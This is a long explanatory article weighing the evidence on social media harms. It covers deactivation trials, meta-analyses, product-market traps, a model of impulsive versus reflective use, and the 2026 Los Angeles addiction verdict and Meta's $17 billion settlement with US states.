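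After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook for the extra five weeks improved a combined index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes.

These effects are small. The Facebook gain would move someone at the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the improvement was equivalent to about 4% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by about 0.27 SD on average in trials, so leaving Facebook improved it about a fifth as much.

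The experiment mostly compared using one app with using others. In phone logs from about a quarter of the participants, people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes on it and moved all of that time to other apps, so more time offline can't explain the Instagram result. If TikTok and YouTube affect people's moods similarly, the experiment would also understate the effect of leaving all of them at once.

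Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111 standard deviations), while the effect of leaving Facebook was larger for people over 35. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are less reliable than the main results. The finding for young women fits the common worry that Instagram encourages them to compare themselves with others.

A few people could benefit a lot even if the average gain is small. If one Facebook user in 20 gained 1.2 SD, enough to go from the 50th percentile to the 88th, and nobody else gained anything, the average would still be 0.06 SD. The heaviest users and people who were unhappy to start with seem the most likely to benefit, but neither group gained clearly more than the other participants. If all the benefit had gone to the heavier half of users, that half would have gained 0.12 SD, and the researchers would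 probably have detected the difference in an experiment this large. However, they did not compare compulsive users with others, and many heavy users are not compulsive.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part. Participants also had to accept $25 a week, which excluded anyone who valued four weeks on the platform at more than $100. Some of those people would probably have missed it badly, so the study may overstate the benefit of leaving. Others may have refused because they could not imagine stopping, and they might have benefited most.

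The study also shows that survey research can mislead. Allcott and colleagues checked what they would have concluded from the same data without randomising. When they compared heavier with lighter users, or followed the same users over time, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes suggested the opposite effect.

### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Most other trials of giving up social media are very small. Two one-week trials with about 150 people each found gains of 0.02 SD and 0.47 SD, so either alone would be a poor guide. The seven earlier trials that Allcott and colleagues considered most comparable found an average gain of 0.11 SD.

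Reviews that pool more trials reach different conclusions. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covers ten studies with 4,674 participants and finds no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. *The effects of social media restriction* covers 32 articles and finds a gain in well-being of 0.17 SD. The most favourable of these reviews, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, covers 35 studies and finds improvements of 0.22 SD in depressive symptoms, 0.19 in anxiety and 0.36 in well-being, although the last figure could plausibly be from 0.10 to 0.63.

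Part of the disagreement is about which experiments to include. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies in 2024 and concluded that the effect of social media was not statistically different from zero. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* objects that seven of the 27 did not ask anyone to cut down. Those seven showed people social media, usually in a laboratory and for half an hour or less. The objection is fair, because looking at Instagram for ten minutes does not test the effect of giving it up for two weeks. The newsletter is not neutral, because it belongs to Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health.

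Ferguson also did not examine how long people stayed away. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed his data taking duration into account and concluded that cutting down helps. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* argues that very short trials pick up withdrawal, when people feel worse before they feel better. The review of 35 studies also found larger effects on depression in longer trials. But the evidence on length is mixed. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes one trial in which limiting use to ten minutes a day for nine weeks did not change well-being, and another in which four weeks of abstinence had no effect.

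The 2020 experiment deserves more weight than any of these reviews. Its final surveys had over 31,000 participants, more than four times as many as the 35 studies combined, and its estimates are much smaller. One likely reason for the difference is that small trials with striking results are easier to publish. Another is that many of the small trials restricted all social media, so people couldn't switch to a rival app.

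Expectations may also inflate the results of the smaller trials. People who give up social media know they have done so, and many have heard that it should make them happier. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* points out that comparing them with people who carry on as usual may not rule out this effect. Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem by having both groups leave for at least a week, though people who stayed away for six weeks could still guess what the researchers hoped to find.

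These doubts make it hard to accept the most ambitious claim in *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, that a short-term worldwide reduction in use could plausibly prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. The trials behind this estimate mostly lasted one to three weeks and mostly involved college-aged people, but the calculation applies their results to users of every age in every country.

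Being told to cut down on social media may help people less than actually cutting down. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults, some of whom were told to use social media for no more than 30 or 60 minutes a day. This group's mental health did not improve, but the vast majority of them exceeded their limits, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who keep to them.

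Some people feel worse without social media. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* mentions a trial in which participants became lonelier and their well-being fell, and a review in which abstinence increased boredom and craving. When the average gain is small, then, some people may be relieved to be away while others have lost touch with their friends.

### Teenagers who stopped while their friends stayed on

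Much public worry is about teenagers, but most trials involve students or older adults. All the participants in the review of 32 articles were college students or adults, with an average age of 23. Teenagers may depend more on these apps for friendships, so they could lose more by leaving, but they could also gain more if they are more vulnerable to harm.

The British government commissioned one of the few studies of this age group. For Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), researchers interviewed teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents before and after a month of restrictions. Some teenagers were limited to 15 minutes a day on each app, some could not use the apps between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., and others deleted them. The restrictions covered Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit, but not WhatsApp or YouTube.

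Teenagers in all three groups reported better sleep and moods, and more time with their families. Many also felt cut off, because their friends were still making plans in Snapchat groups. Those who deleted the apps reported the greatest calm and concentration, but also the greatest disruption to their friendships. After the first week, many became less frustrated, and some saw their friends more in person.

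This study can't show that the restrictions caused the improvements. The researchers assigned teenagers to groups partly by preference, some teenagers switched to an easier restriction, and nobody logged their use. The month also included a school holiday with good weather. But the interviews suggest that a teenager might support a restriction for everyone and resist the same restriction for herself because she would lose much less if her friends left too.

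### Using a product and wishing it did not exist

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this idea on more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By this usual measure, both platforms make their users better off.

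The researchers then asked about a campus-wide deactivation. If the other participating students at their university had also received an offer to leave, the average user would need to be paid only $39 to give up TikTok, or $37 to give up Instagram, since a platform is less useful when fewer friends are on it.

Finally, the researchers asked each student to choose whether all participating students, themselves included, would keep their accounts or deactivate them for four weeks. Further choices added money to one side until the researchers could work out how much each student's preference was worth to them. The average TikTok user would pay $24 to have everyone deactivate, and the average Instagram user would pay $6. Overall, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to give up money for this, even though about nine in ten had wanted to be paid to deactivate alone.

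The same person can rationally make both choices. In the table, zero is the well-being of a student at a university where nobody uses TikTok, and the other figures are averages over four weeks:

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| She does not use TikTok | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79, the cost of being left out, follows from the students' other answers. Using TikTok when everyone else does leaves a student $24 worse off than if nobody used it, and she would need to be paid another $55 to give it up alone (−24 − 55 = −79).

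While other students use TikTok, she is better off using it too, because −$24 is better than −$79. But she would be better off still if nobody used it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It doesn't require addiction or weakness of will. Students ask a high price to quit by themselves partly because it is unpleasant to be the only one who has left.

The right-hand column shows that if everyone else left, she would gain $39 by going back. This might be because she likes the videos but dislikes having her classmates on the app, or because she enjoys being one of the few who know the latest trends. The trap is therefore hard to escape, since an agreement to leave would tend to fail unless something enforced it.

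The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to test whether students just dislike technology companies, or dislike seeing their friends on their phones. Students wanted payment to have everyone lose the map apps. This result also answers the objection that some students may have chosen a campus-wide deactivation out of generosity, because they knew the researchers would pay their classmates for leaving. Their classmates would also have been paid to give up map apps, and generosity was not enough to make students give those up.

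*Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports why students stayed on platforms they wished everyone would leave. Among these students, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users said their main reason was the fear of missing out. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction.

The evidence for a trap is less consistent for TikTok than the payments suggest. When the researchers asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes, but only 33% of TikTok users did. So a good many TikTok users would pay for everyone on campus to take four weeks off but don't want the app to disappear, perhaps because they mainly want a break from it.

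The sample also leaned towards people who were unhappy with the platforms. Only 46% of Instagram users were willing to join the deactivation study, and 57% of them would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. Combining the two groups gives about 47% (0.46 × 57 + 0.54 × 39), which is still a large share of Instagram's users. Some who refused were probably in the trap too, since 41% said they did not want to be without their account while their friends were still there.

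The researchers never ran the campus-wide deactivation. They had said they would do so only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they came nowhere near that number. They acknowledge that this approach may be near the boundary of deception. Students took the possibility seriously, on average putting the chance of the Instagram deactivation at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were more eager for everyone to leave. But their answers are predictions about a situation they had not experienced. Some may have exaggerated how left out they would feel if they quit alone, or how pleasant a campus without TikTok would be.

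### When a whole group joins or leaves

If the trap is real, experiments that take one person at a time off social media measure only part of its effect. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that social media could have done great harm to teenagers as a group even if these trials find small effects. A teenager who quits still lives among friends who are on their phones, and may still compare herself with others in ways she learned online. Three weeks away also can't undo several years of use, and quitting may have a smaller effect than joining did.

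Felton's argument removes an objection to the claim of great harm, but it isn't evidence for the claim. The trial results are just as compatible with social media having no effect on teenagers as a group. To find out, researchers need cases in which whole groups start or stop together.

Facebook opened to one college after another in 2004 and 2005, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not. According to Allcott and colleagues, mental health worsened by 0.085 SD when Facebook arrived. This effect is about 40% larger than the gain from staying off Facebook in 2020 but still small, which is some evidence against enormous effects on whole groups. However, Facebook had no news feed at first and far fewer users, so the result may be a poor guide to how TikTok affects a school today.

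Better tests are coming in Britain, where the government announced a social media ban in June 2026. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026) describes a study that will use two decades of data to look for changes in young people's health under the new restrictions. A national ban leaves no similar group of British teenagers for comparison, so other changes in the same years could distort the result. A randomised trial led by Born in Bradford, a health research programme, avoids this problem. It restricts social media for entire school classes, so teenagers can stop along with their classmates.

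## How to tell compulsive use from a convenience people value

People who leave Facebook or Instagram feel slightly better on average, but that average covers both evenings they enjoyed and evenings they wasted. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, rejected the idea that people can be clinically addicted to social media when he testified in Los Angeles in February 2026 (Ortutay, 2026). But he said that "problematic use" definitely happens, and Newsday quotes him defining it as "someone spending more time on Instagram than they feel good about". The dispute is therefore about how much use is problematic and how to recognise it.

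### The case for convenience

Nobody has to open TikTok, and deleting it takes seconds. Someone who has used it every day for three years knows what she will get from it. Economists usually infer from such behaviour that people want what they choose, which is known as revealed preference. Her calling herself addicted does little to weaken that inference, because people use the word loosely. Instagram's CEO, Adam Mosseri, testified that he had probably said he was addicted to a Netflix show after a late-night binge, according to The Star's *Instagram CEO denies addiction claims in landmark US trial* (2026).

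Many of the features that critics object to also save effort. Autoplay spares a viewer from reaching for the remote, and a personalised feed spares her from searching through millions of videos. One-click purchase and navigation apps are convenient in the same way, since a shopper needn't retype her address and a driver needn't study a map. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) offers some evidence that personalisation benefits people. It cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a standard list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. But choosing a product is simpler than watching a feed, because a shopper pays for what she picks and usually stops once she has it.

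Earlier media caused similar alarm. Critics worried about novels in the eighteenth century and about radio serials in the 1930s, and in 1954 the US Senate held hearings on whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency. Few people worry about any of these today. This history is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't show that the current worry is mistaken. Recommender-driven platforms also differ from these earlier media because they can choose what each person sees next based on how long that person looked at previous items.

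The remaining argument is about paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. An outsider doesn't know how tiring someone's day was or how much an hour of silly videos cheers her up. Critics may also be judging her taste, since nobody proposes a law against reading a Russian novel until two in the morning, which would leave her just as tired the next day. The argument is weaker for children, whose choices parents and governments override all the time. It is strong for adults, provided that their choices show what they want.

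### An impulsive self and a reflective self

That condition can fail. A party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may want more, or may wish that the host would take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a mathematical model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Four quantities determine what happens when she opens a feed:

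- **Value (v)** is what the reflective self gets from each video while she is still interested.
- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self.
- **The outside option (W)** is what the time spent on one video would be worth if she did something else.

The impulsive self reacts to each video first. If the video appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one, even if her reflective self has had enough. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue or leave. The user opens the app only if her reflective self expects the whole visit to be worthwhile, including the part it won't control.

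On average, the results are:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In the formula for videos watched, 1/(1 − q) is the number of videos she wants to watch, and p/(1 − p) is the number she watches after she has had enough. She gains a net v − W from each video she wants and loses W on each of the others, which give her nothing.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. A platform can make its original feed stickier (raising p) or better (raising q).

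| | Moreishness (p) | Span (q) | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Stickier feed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Better feed | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 |

Both changes increase viewing from six videos to nine. The stickier feed lowers the net value from 4 to 1, while the better feed raises it from 4 to 7.

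If the platform keeps raising p, she watches more and gets less from it. When p reaches about 0.83, she watches ten videos per visit and gains nothing overall. Any further increase makes her stop opening the app, so her viewing drops from ten videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this could explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

In practice, a moreish video is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.8. With no moreishness, she watches five videos and gets a net value of 5. At p = 0.5 she watches six and gets 6.5, but at p = 0.9 she watches 14 and gets only 0.5. Making videos more moreish can therefore help users up to a point and then harm them, while time spent rises throughout.

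### Why usage data cannot tell them apart

The platform's records would show nine videos per visit for both the stickier feed and the better one. Engineers who tested either against the original would see a 50% increase in viewing and probably keep it. They could mistakenly keep the stickier feed even if they cared only about users' happiness, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform does. The model therefore implies that removing the advertising motive would not be enough to prevent this mistake, because a well-meaning company would still need to know why people were staying.

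People can also spend longer on a service without any loss of self-control. Raghavan (2022) gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, a summary of the research. One clear video might solve her problem in three minutes, while a series of confusing ones would keep her watching much longer and leave her worse off, even though she chose to watch each one.

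More detailed data could help a little. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a stickier feed drives away people who have better things to do, so longer visits combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign. But this assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will go. Real users may return out of habit, which the model leaves out, or for fear of missing what their friends are doing. A steady number of visitors is therefore not enough to show that a feed is good for them.

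The model shows that use and benefit can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do, because the numbers above are invented. Researchers can't read p or q from a log, so to study real feeds they have to ask people questions.

### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each participant, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They showed participants both sets in a random order and asked about each tweet, including whether they wanted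 to see tweets like it.

People rated tweets slightly higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed (by 0.06 SD), but they rated political tweets 0.18 SD lower. That would move a political tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side (0.24 SD). They made readers feel angrier, though also a little happier.

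Twitter's own experiments found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform. But people rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher overall, and they rated the ranked political tweets lower. If the extra time meant that people were getting much more of what they wanted, the overall difference should have been larger. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can differ, though defenders of ranking can also cite the overall result because it slightly favours the ranked feed.

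The study by Milli and colleagues supports the idea that a ranking can fail to give people what they say they want, but it does not estimate compulsive use. It did not measure how long participants spent on Twitter, whether they had meant to stop or whether they regretted it. It also covered only the start of a feed on one occasion, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally.

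Newer research on X found a similar result for people's values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. An AI model then labelled the values expressed in the posts available to each user. People tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their values (an average correlation of 0.30). But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote values the user cared about less (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and a repeat of the study found a very slight match for Republicans.

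The posts that people liked and reposted generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, perhaps because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement recorded, but the formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think this could lead the software to show people more posts they disagree with, though they have not tested this causally. If they are right, a platform could learn more about what people value from some kinds of behaviour than from others, without relying entirely on surveys.

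### Does the reflective self know best?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, but there are reasons to doubt this. People can tell a researcher that they would like fewer celebrity videos and more documentaries without having to act on it, and the answer may describe the person they would like to be. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers partly for this reason.

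Reflection doesn't always lead to admirable choices either. From about 20 tweets collected for each person, Milli and colleagues selected the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The pool was small, and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so a larger pool might have given a better result.

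When people are asked also matters. Someone who plans her evening at breakfast may underestimate how much she will need to relax. The next morning she feels the tiredness but no longer the pleasure, so she may judge herself too harshly.

Still, the impulse to watch another video is a response to that video alone, while a judgement made on reflection can take into account both the video and the lost sleep. People sometimes back such judgements with money, as they did in the experiment that attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. A wish that someone has both before and after a session, and would give something up to fulfil, deserves much more weight than a general feeling that one ought to read more.

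Some tools try to collect people's considered wishes while they use a feed. *Compass* (2026) describes one that lets users write instructions about what they want to see more or less of. In its example, a viewer called Alice watches several video-game clips, realises she has been drawn in and dislikes the next one, and the tool offers to help her avoid such videos in future. This is not paternalism, since Alice makes the final decision, whereas it would be paternalistic to remove video-game clips from everybody's feed because she regrets watching them.

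### Five tests

No single question separates compulsion from convenience, but several together can provide useful evidence.

**Do users regret it later?** Researchers can ask people the next day how much of a session they would undo, or compare satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. In the numerical example, a visit to the stickier feed is worth 1 on average, whether the user watches one video or 20. On the better feed, a visit is worth 1 with one video and about 17 with 20. Satisfaction that rises with session length is therefore a good sign. Minimising regret is a poor goal, though, because a person who never opens the app has none.

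When people choose to limit their use, and especially when they pay to do so, that is stronger evidence of compulsion than complaints are. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking whether more users add break reminders as a platform increases engagement. If they do, the platform may be gaining time at their expense. This test misses people who don't realise they have a problem, and some people who set limits may just be unusually organised.

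One test is whether a slight obstacle stops the viewer. Someone who leaves because the next video needs a button press can't have wanted it much. Platforms could use this to compare types of content. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. The test is good at finding absent-minded use, but it may miss the most serious cases, because someone with a strong compulsion will press the button just as an enthusiast does.

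**What did it replace?** The same session can be worthwhile on a train and harmful the night before an exam. In the example, if her time becomes more valuable and the outside option rises from 1 to 1.2, the net value of the stickier feed falls from 1 to −0.8. She would then be better off not opening the app, but she may open it anyway if she expects to watch only two or three videos.

**Would she want it if nobody else had it?** This test checks for a trap in which people use a platform mainly because everyone else does. Only about 5% of map-app users told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would prefer a world without such apps, a far smaller share than for TikTok or Instagram. But preferring a world without a product doesn't prove compulsion. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex would prefer a world without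 them. Those buyers were probably competing for status rather than buying compulsively.

The reasons people give for using a platform they wish did not exist can help to separate loss of control from social pressure. Among such users, 33% of those on TikTok said they still used it because it was addictive or they couldn't control themselves, compared with 11% of those on Instagram. Fear of missing out, a form of social pressure, was a much more common reason on Instagram.

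### A map, a series and a feed at midnight

The table applies the tests to three services. The percentages come from Bursztyn and colleagues, and the other entries are judgements about a typical adult user.

| Test | Map app in a strange town | Streaming series in the evening | Short-video feed at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later regret | Rare | Occasional | Common if she meant to be asleep |
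| Wish for limits | Very rare | Occasional | More common |
| Effect of a slight obstacle | Little | Shorter sessions | Stops some people, but not others |
| What it replaces | Working out the route | Other leisure, sometimes sleep | Often sleep |
| Would prefer a world without it | About 5% | Unknown, probably few | 33% of TikTok users |

The map app is a convenience by every test. A driver may depend on it completely and use it every day, but she uses it to get where she wants to go and closes it when she arrives. Heavy use and dependence are therefore not enough to show harm.

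The tests give conflicting results for the series. In the Netflix experiment, people had shorter sessions without autoplay, yet nearly all of them had said beforehand that they felt in control. They may have been slightly overusing Netflix without noticing. Or they may not have much minded whether they watched another episode, in which case autoplay did them little harm or good. Asking them the next morning about the particular episodes that had started automatically would help to decide between these explanations.

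Whether watching a feed at midnight is compulsive depends on the person, even though use at that hour looks worst. A student with an exam at nine has probably lost control if she meant to sleep at eleven, dismisses the time limit she set herself and is angry about it in the morning. A nurse who has just finished a late shift and can sleep until ten may watch the same videos for just as long without having planned to stop or regretting it later. The platform's logs could be identical for both.

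Other cases stay unclear even with all the answers. A man with insomnia might regret every night he spends on TikTok, though he would have been lying awake anyway. His regret suggests compulsion, but the time he gave up was worth little to him. A teenager might lose an hour's sleep every night, feel no regret and refuse any limit, because all her friends are online at that hour. She says she is doing what she wants, yet she might happily go to sleep if they all logged off at eleven. Her parents could reasonably take the phone away because she is 14, but they would need a better reason if she were 24.

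## How courts and regulators define addictive design

Lawyers and regulators use "addictive design" for features that they blame for excessive or compulsive use, but they have no common definition. American juries decide whether a company was careless or misled the public. European regulators examine whether a platform has dealt properly with the risks it creates. Some American states have named the features they want to restrict. Legal rules have to apply to the feed, which is a problem because the same feed serves different people, such as a student and a nurse who watch the same videos at midnight.

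### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. If a stranger's video encourages a girl to starve herself, her parents generally can't sue Instagram for showing it to her. But they can try to sue over how Instagram works, by arguing that the app is a product and its maker is responsible for the design, as a carmaker is responsible for the brakes.

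California courts consider a product's design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the safer designs that were practical. For autoplay, a jury using the second test would weigh the convenience of not pressing a button against the harm from unplanned viewing. It would also consider that the company could have left autoplay off until a user turned it on. Under either test, liability is strict, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

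*Lemmon v. Snap*, a case about a Snapchat filter, helped make lawsuits over platform design possible. Three young people died in a car crash in 2017 after driving at over 100 miles an hour, and one of them had been using a filter that displayed their speed. Parents argued that the filter encouraged speeding. In 2021 a federal appeals court let them sue because the alleged danger came from Snap's own filter rather than anything a user had posted.

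An endless feed is harder to separate from content, since it consists of posts. In 2023 two judges, each overseeing a large group of lawsuits against social media companies, separated design from content differently. Carolyn Kuhl, in the state court in Los Angeles, rejected strict liability because she thought product law was a poor fit for the platforms. She allowed claims of negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, because the features allegedly harmed users whatever they were watching.

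Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in the federal court in Oakland, ruled on each feature separately. She allowed design claims over weak parental controls, a lack of tools for users to limit their own time, and accounts that were hard to delete. But she held that Section 230 blocked design claims over endless feeds and the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, because a platform could fix these only by publishing less of what its users post. Plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned people of the risks.

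### The Los Angeles verdict

The first plaintiff to reach a jury was a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps' design had led her to use them compulsively and had contributed to depression, a distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. Judge Kuhl told the jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

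Anna Lembke, a Stanford addiction psychiatrist, testified for K.G.M. that social media can be addictive and that young people are especially vulnerable. The jury also heard that K.G.M. once spent 16 hours on Instagram in one day. Mosseri said this sounded like problematic use, but would not call it addiction.

Meta's lawyers argued that her problems had other causes and took the jury through medical records that described emotional abuse and bullying. They also played testimony from someone who had treated her and who did not remember social media as central to her difficulties. YouTube argued that it is more like television than social media and that she had spent very little time on its short videos.

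Much of the research on averages could not settle this dispute. Even if everyone agreed that Instagram seriously harms one teenager in 20, the jury would still have had to decide whether K.G.M. was one of them. California law requires the company's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the only one. If bullying made a girl depressed and an app then made her much worse by keeping her awake every night, the app could be a substantial factor. It would not be one if she would have been just as ill without the app.

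The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). The award was split equally between compensatory and punitive damages, and the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) dates the verdict to 25 March, a day after another jury ruled against Meta in New Mexico. Meta responded that nobody can link something as complex as teenage mental health to a single app.

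On 9 June, the judge refused Meta and Google's requests to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). She also refused them a new trial, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*. Meta had appealed by 10 July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and Google, which owns YouTube, had said after the verdict that it would appeal too. A higher court could reverse the verdict on a point of law, such as the reach of Section 230, without assessing the science.

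The verdict was meant to help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth, but the next cases ended without verdicts. Claims Journal reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with every company.

Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October. The plaintiffs were a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for habits that began in childhood. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both of them, and Meta settled with the 18-year-old on 30 October. Snap, the last defendant, settled three days later, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

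### Meta's settlement with the states

In a different kind of case, the attorneys general of many states had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13. To win on deception, a state must show that Meta told the public something misleading, but it need not show that Instagram made a particular child ill.

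The trial of four states' claims opened before Gonzalez Rogers on 18 August 2026 and lasted about a week. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the settlement. Meta puts the figure at $18 billion. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, think this includes a separate award to Texas.

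The main terms for users under 18 are:

- **Daily use:** Meta will limit them to two hours a day by default.
- **Night-time:** It will block the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. by default.
- **Notifications:** It will block them by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days.
- **Feeds and likes:** It will offer a feed without personalisation and stop showing the number of likes.

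A parent can lift both the two-hour limit and the night-time block, although some news reports called the two-hour limit a hard cap. A teenager can't lift either alone, so these limits are much stricter than a reminder she can dismiss. Meta must also improve its checks on users' ages and pay for an independent auditor. All of these requirements apply only in the United States.

A teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can still open TikTok, so Meta negotiated terms that depend on what other platforms do. If they accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block widens to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Ortutay and Chan report that Meta will also pay about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount. Neither company responded immediately.

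Gonzalez Rogers approved the federal part of the deal, covering 29 states, on the day it was announced, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta must make the main changes within months. Most terms last ten years, but CyberInsider reports that the daily limit and the night-time block initially last five. The states' deal did not end the claims by individuals, so Meta was back in court in Los Angeles in October.

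The settlement includes the default time limits and night-time blocks that Gonzalez Rogers had ruled out as design claims in 2023. Section 230 restricts what plaintiffs can win at trial but doesn't stop a company from agreeing to change its product, so the states obtained changes that a jury might not have had the power to impose.

Some critics think the deal does not address the main problem. In *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026), Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta and the first witness in the trial, objects that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm" and compares it to rationing cigarettes to two hours a day. He wants changes to the recommendations. The feed without personalisation partly meets this demand, but teenagers have to choose it.

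### What a verdict or a settlement proves

A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and in California only nine of the 12 jurors have to agree. Scientists usually demand stronger evidence before they accept that something causes harm. The Los Angeles case also concerned only one woman. Even if the jury was right that Instagram and YouTube seriously harmed her, their average effect on users could be almost anything, including zero.

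Jurors had some advantages over researchers. They heard days of testimony and cross-examination about one person's life, and saw internal documents that outsiders rarely see. A survey of 10,000 teenagers can't show why one of them spent 16 hours on Instagram. But nobody could observe what K.G.M. would have been like without the apps, and sympathy for a plaintiff may sway jurors in ways that data does not.

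A settlement is much weaker evidence, because the company is also paying to avoid risk. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties in the four states' case could theoretically reach $1.4 trillion. Even a 1.3% chance of that maximum would have an expected cost of about $18 billion, more than the most Meta will pay under the deal. Legal experts called the maximum unlikely or impossible, so Meta's real calculation must have been different. Still, a company could settle for this kind of reason while being fairly confident of its science.

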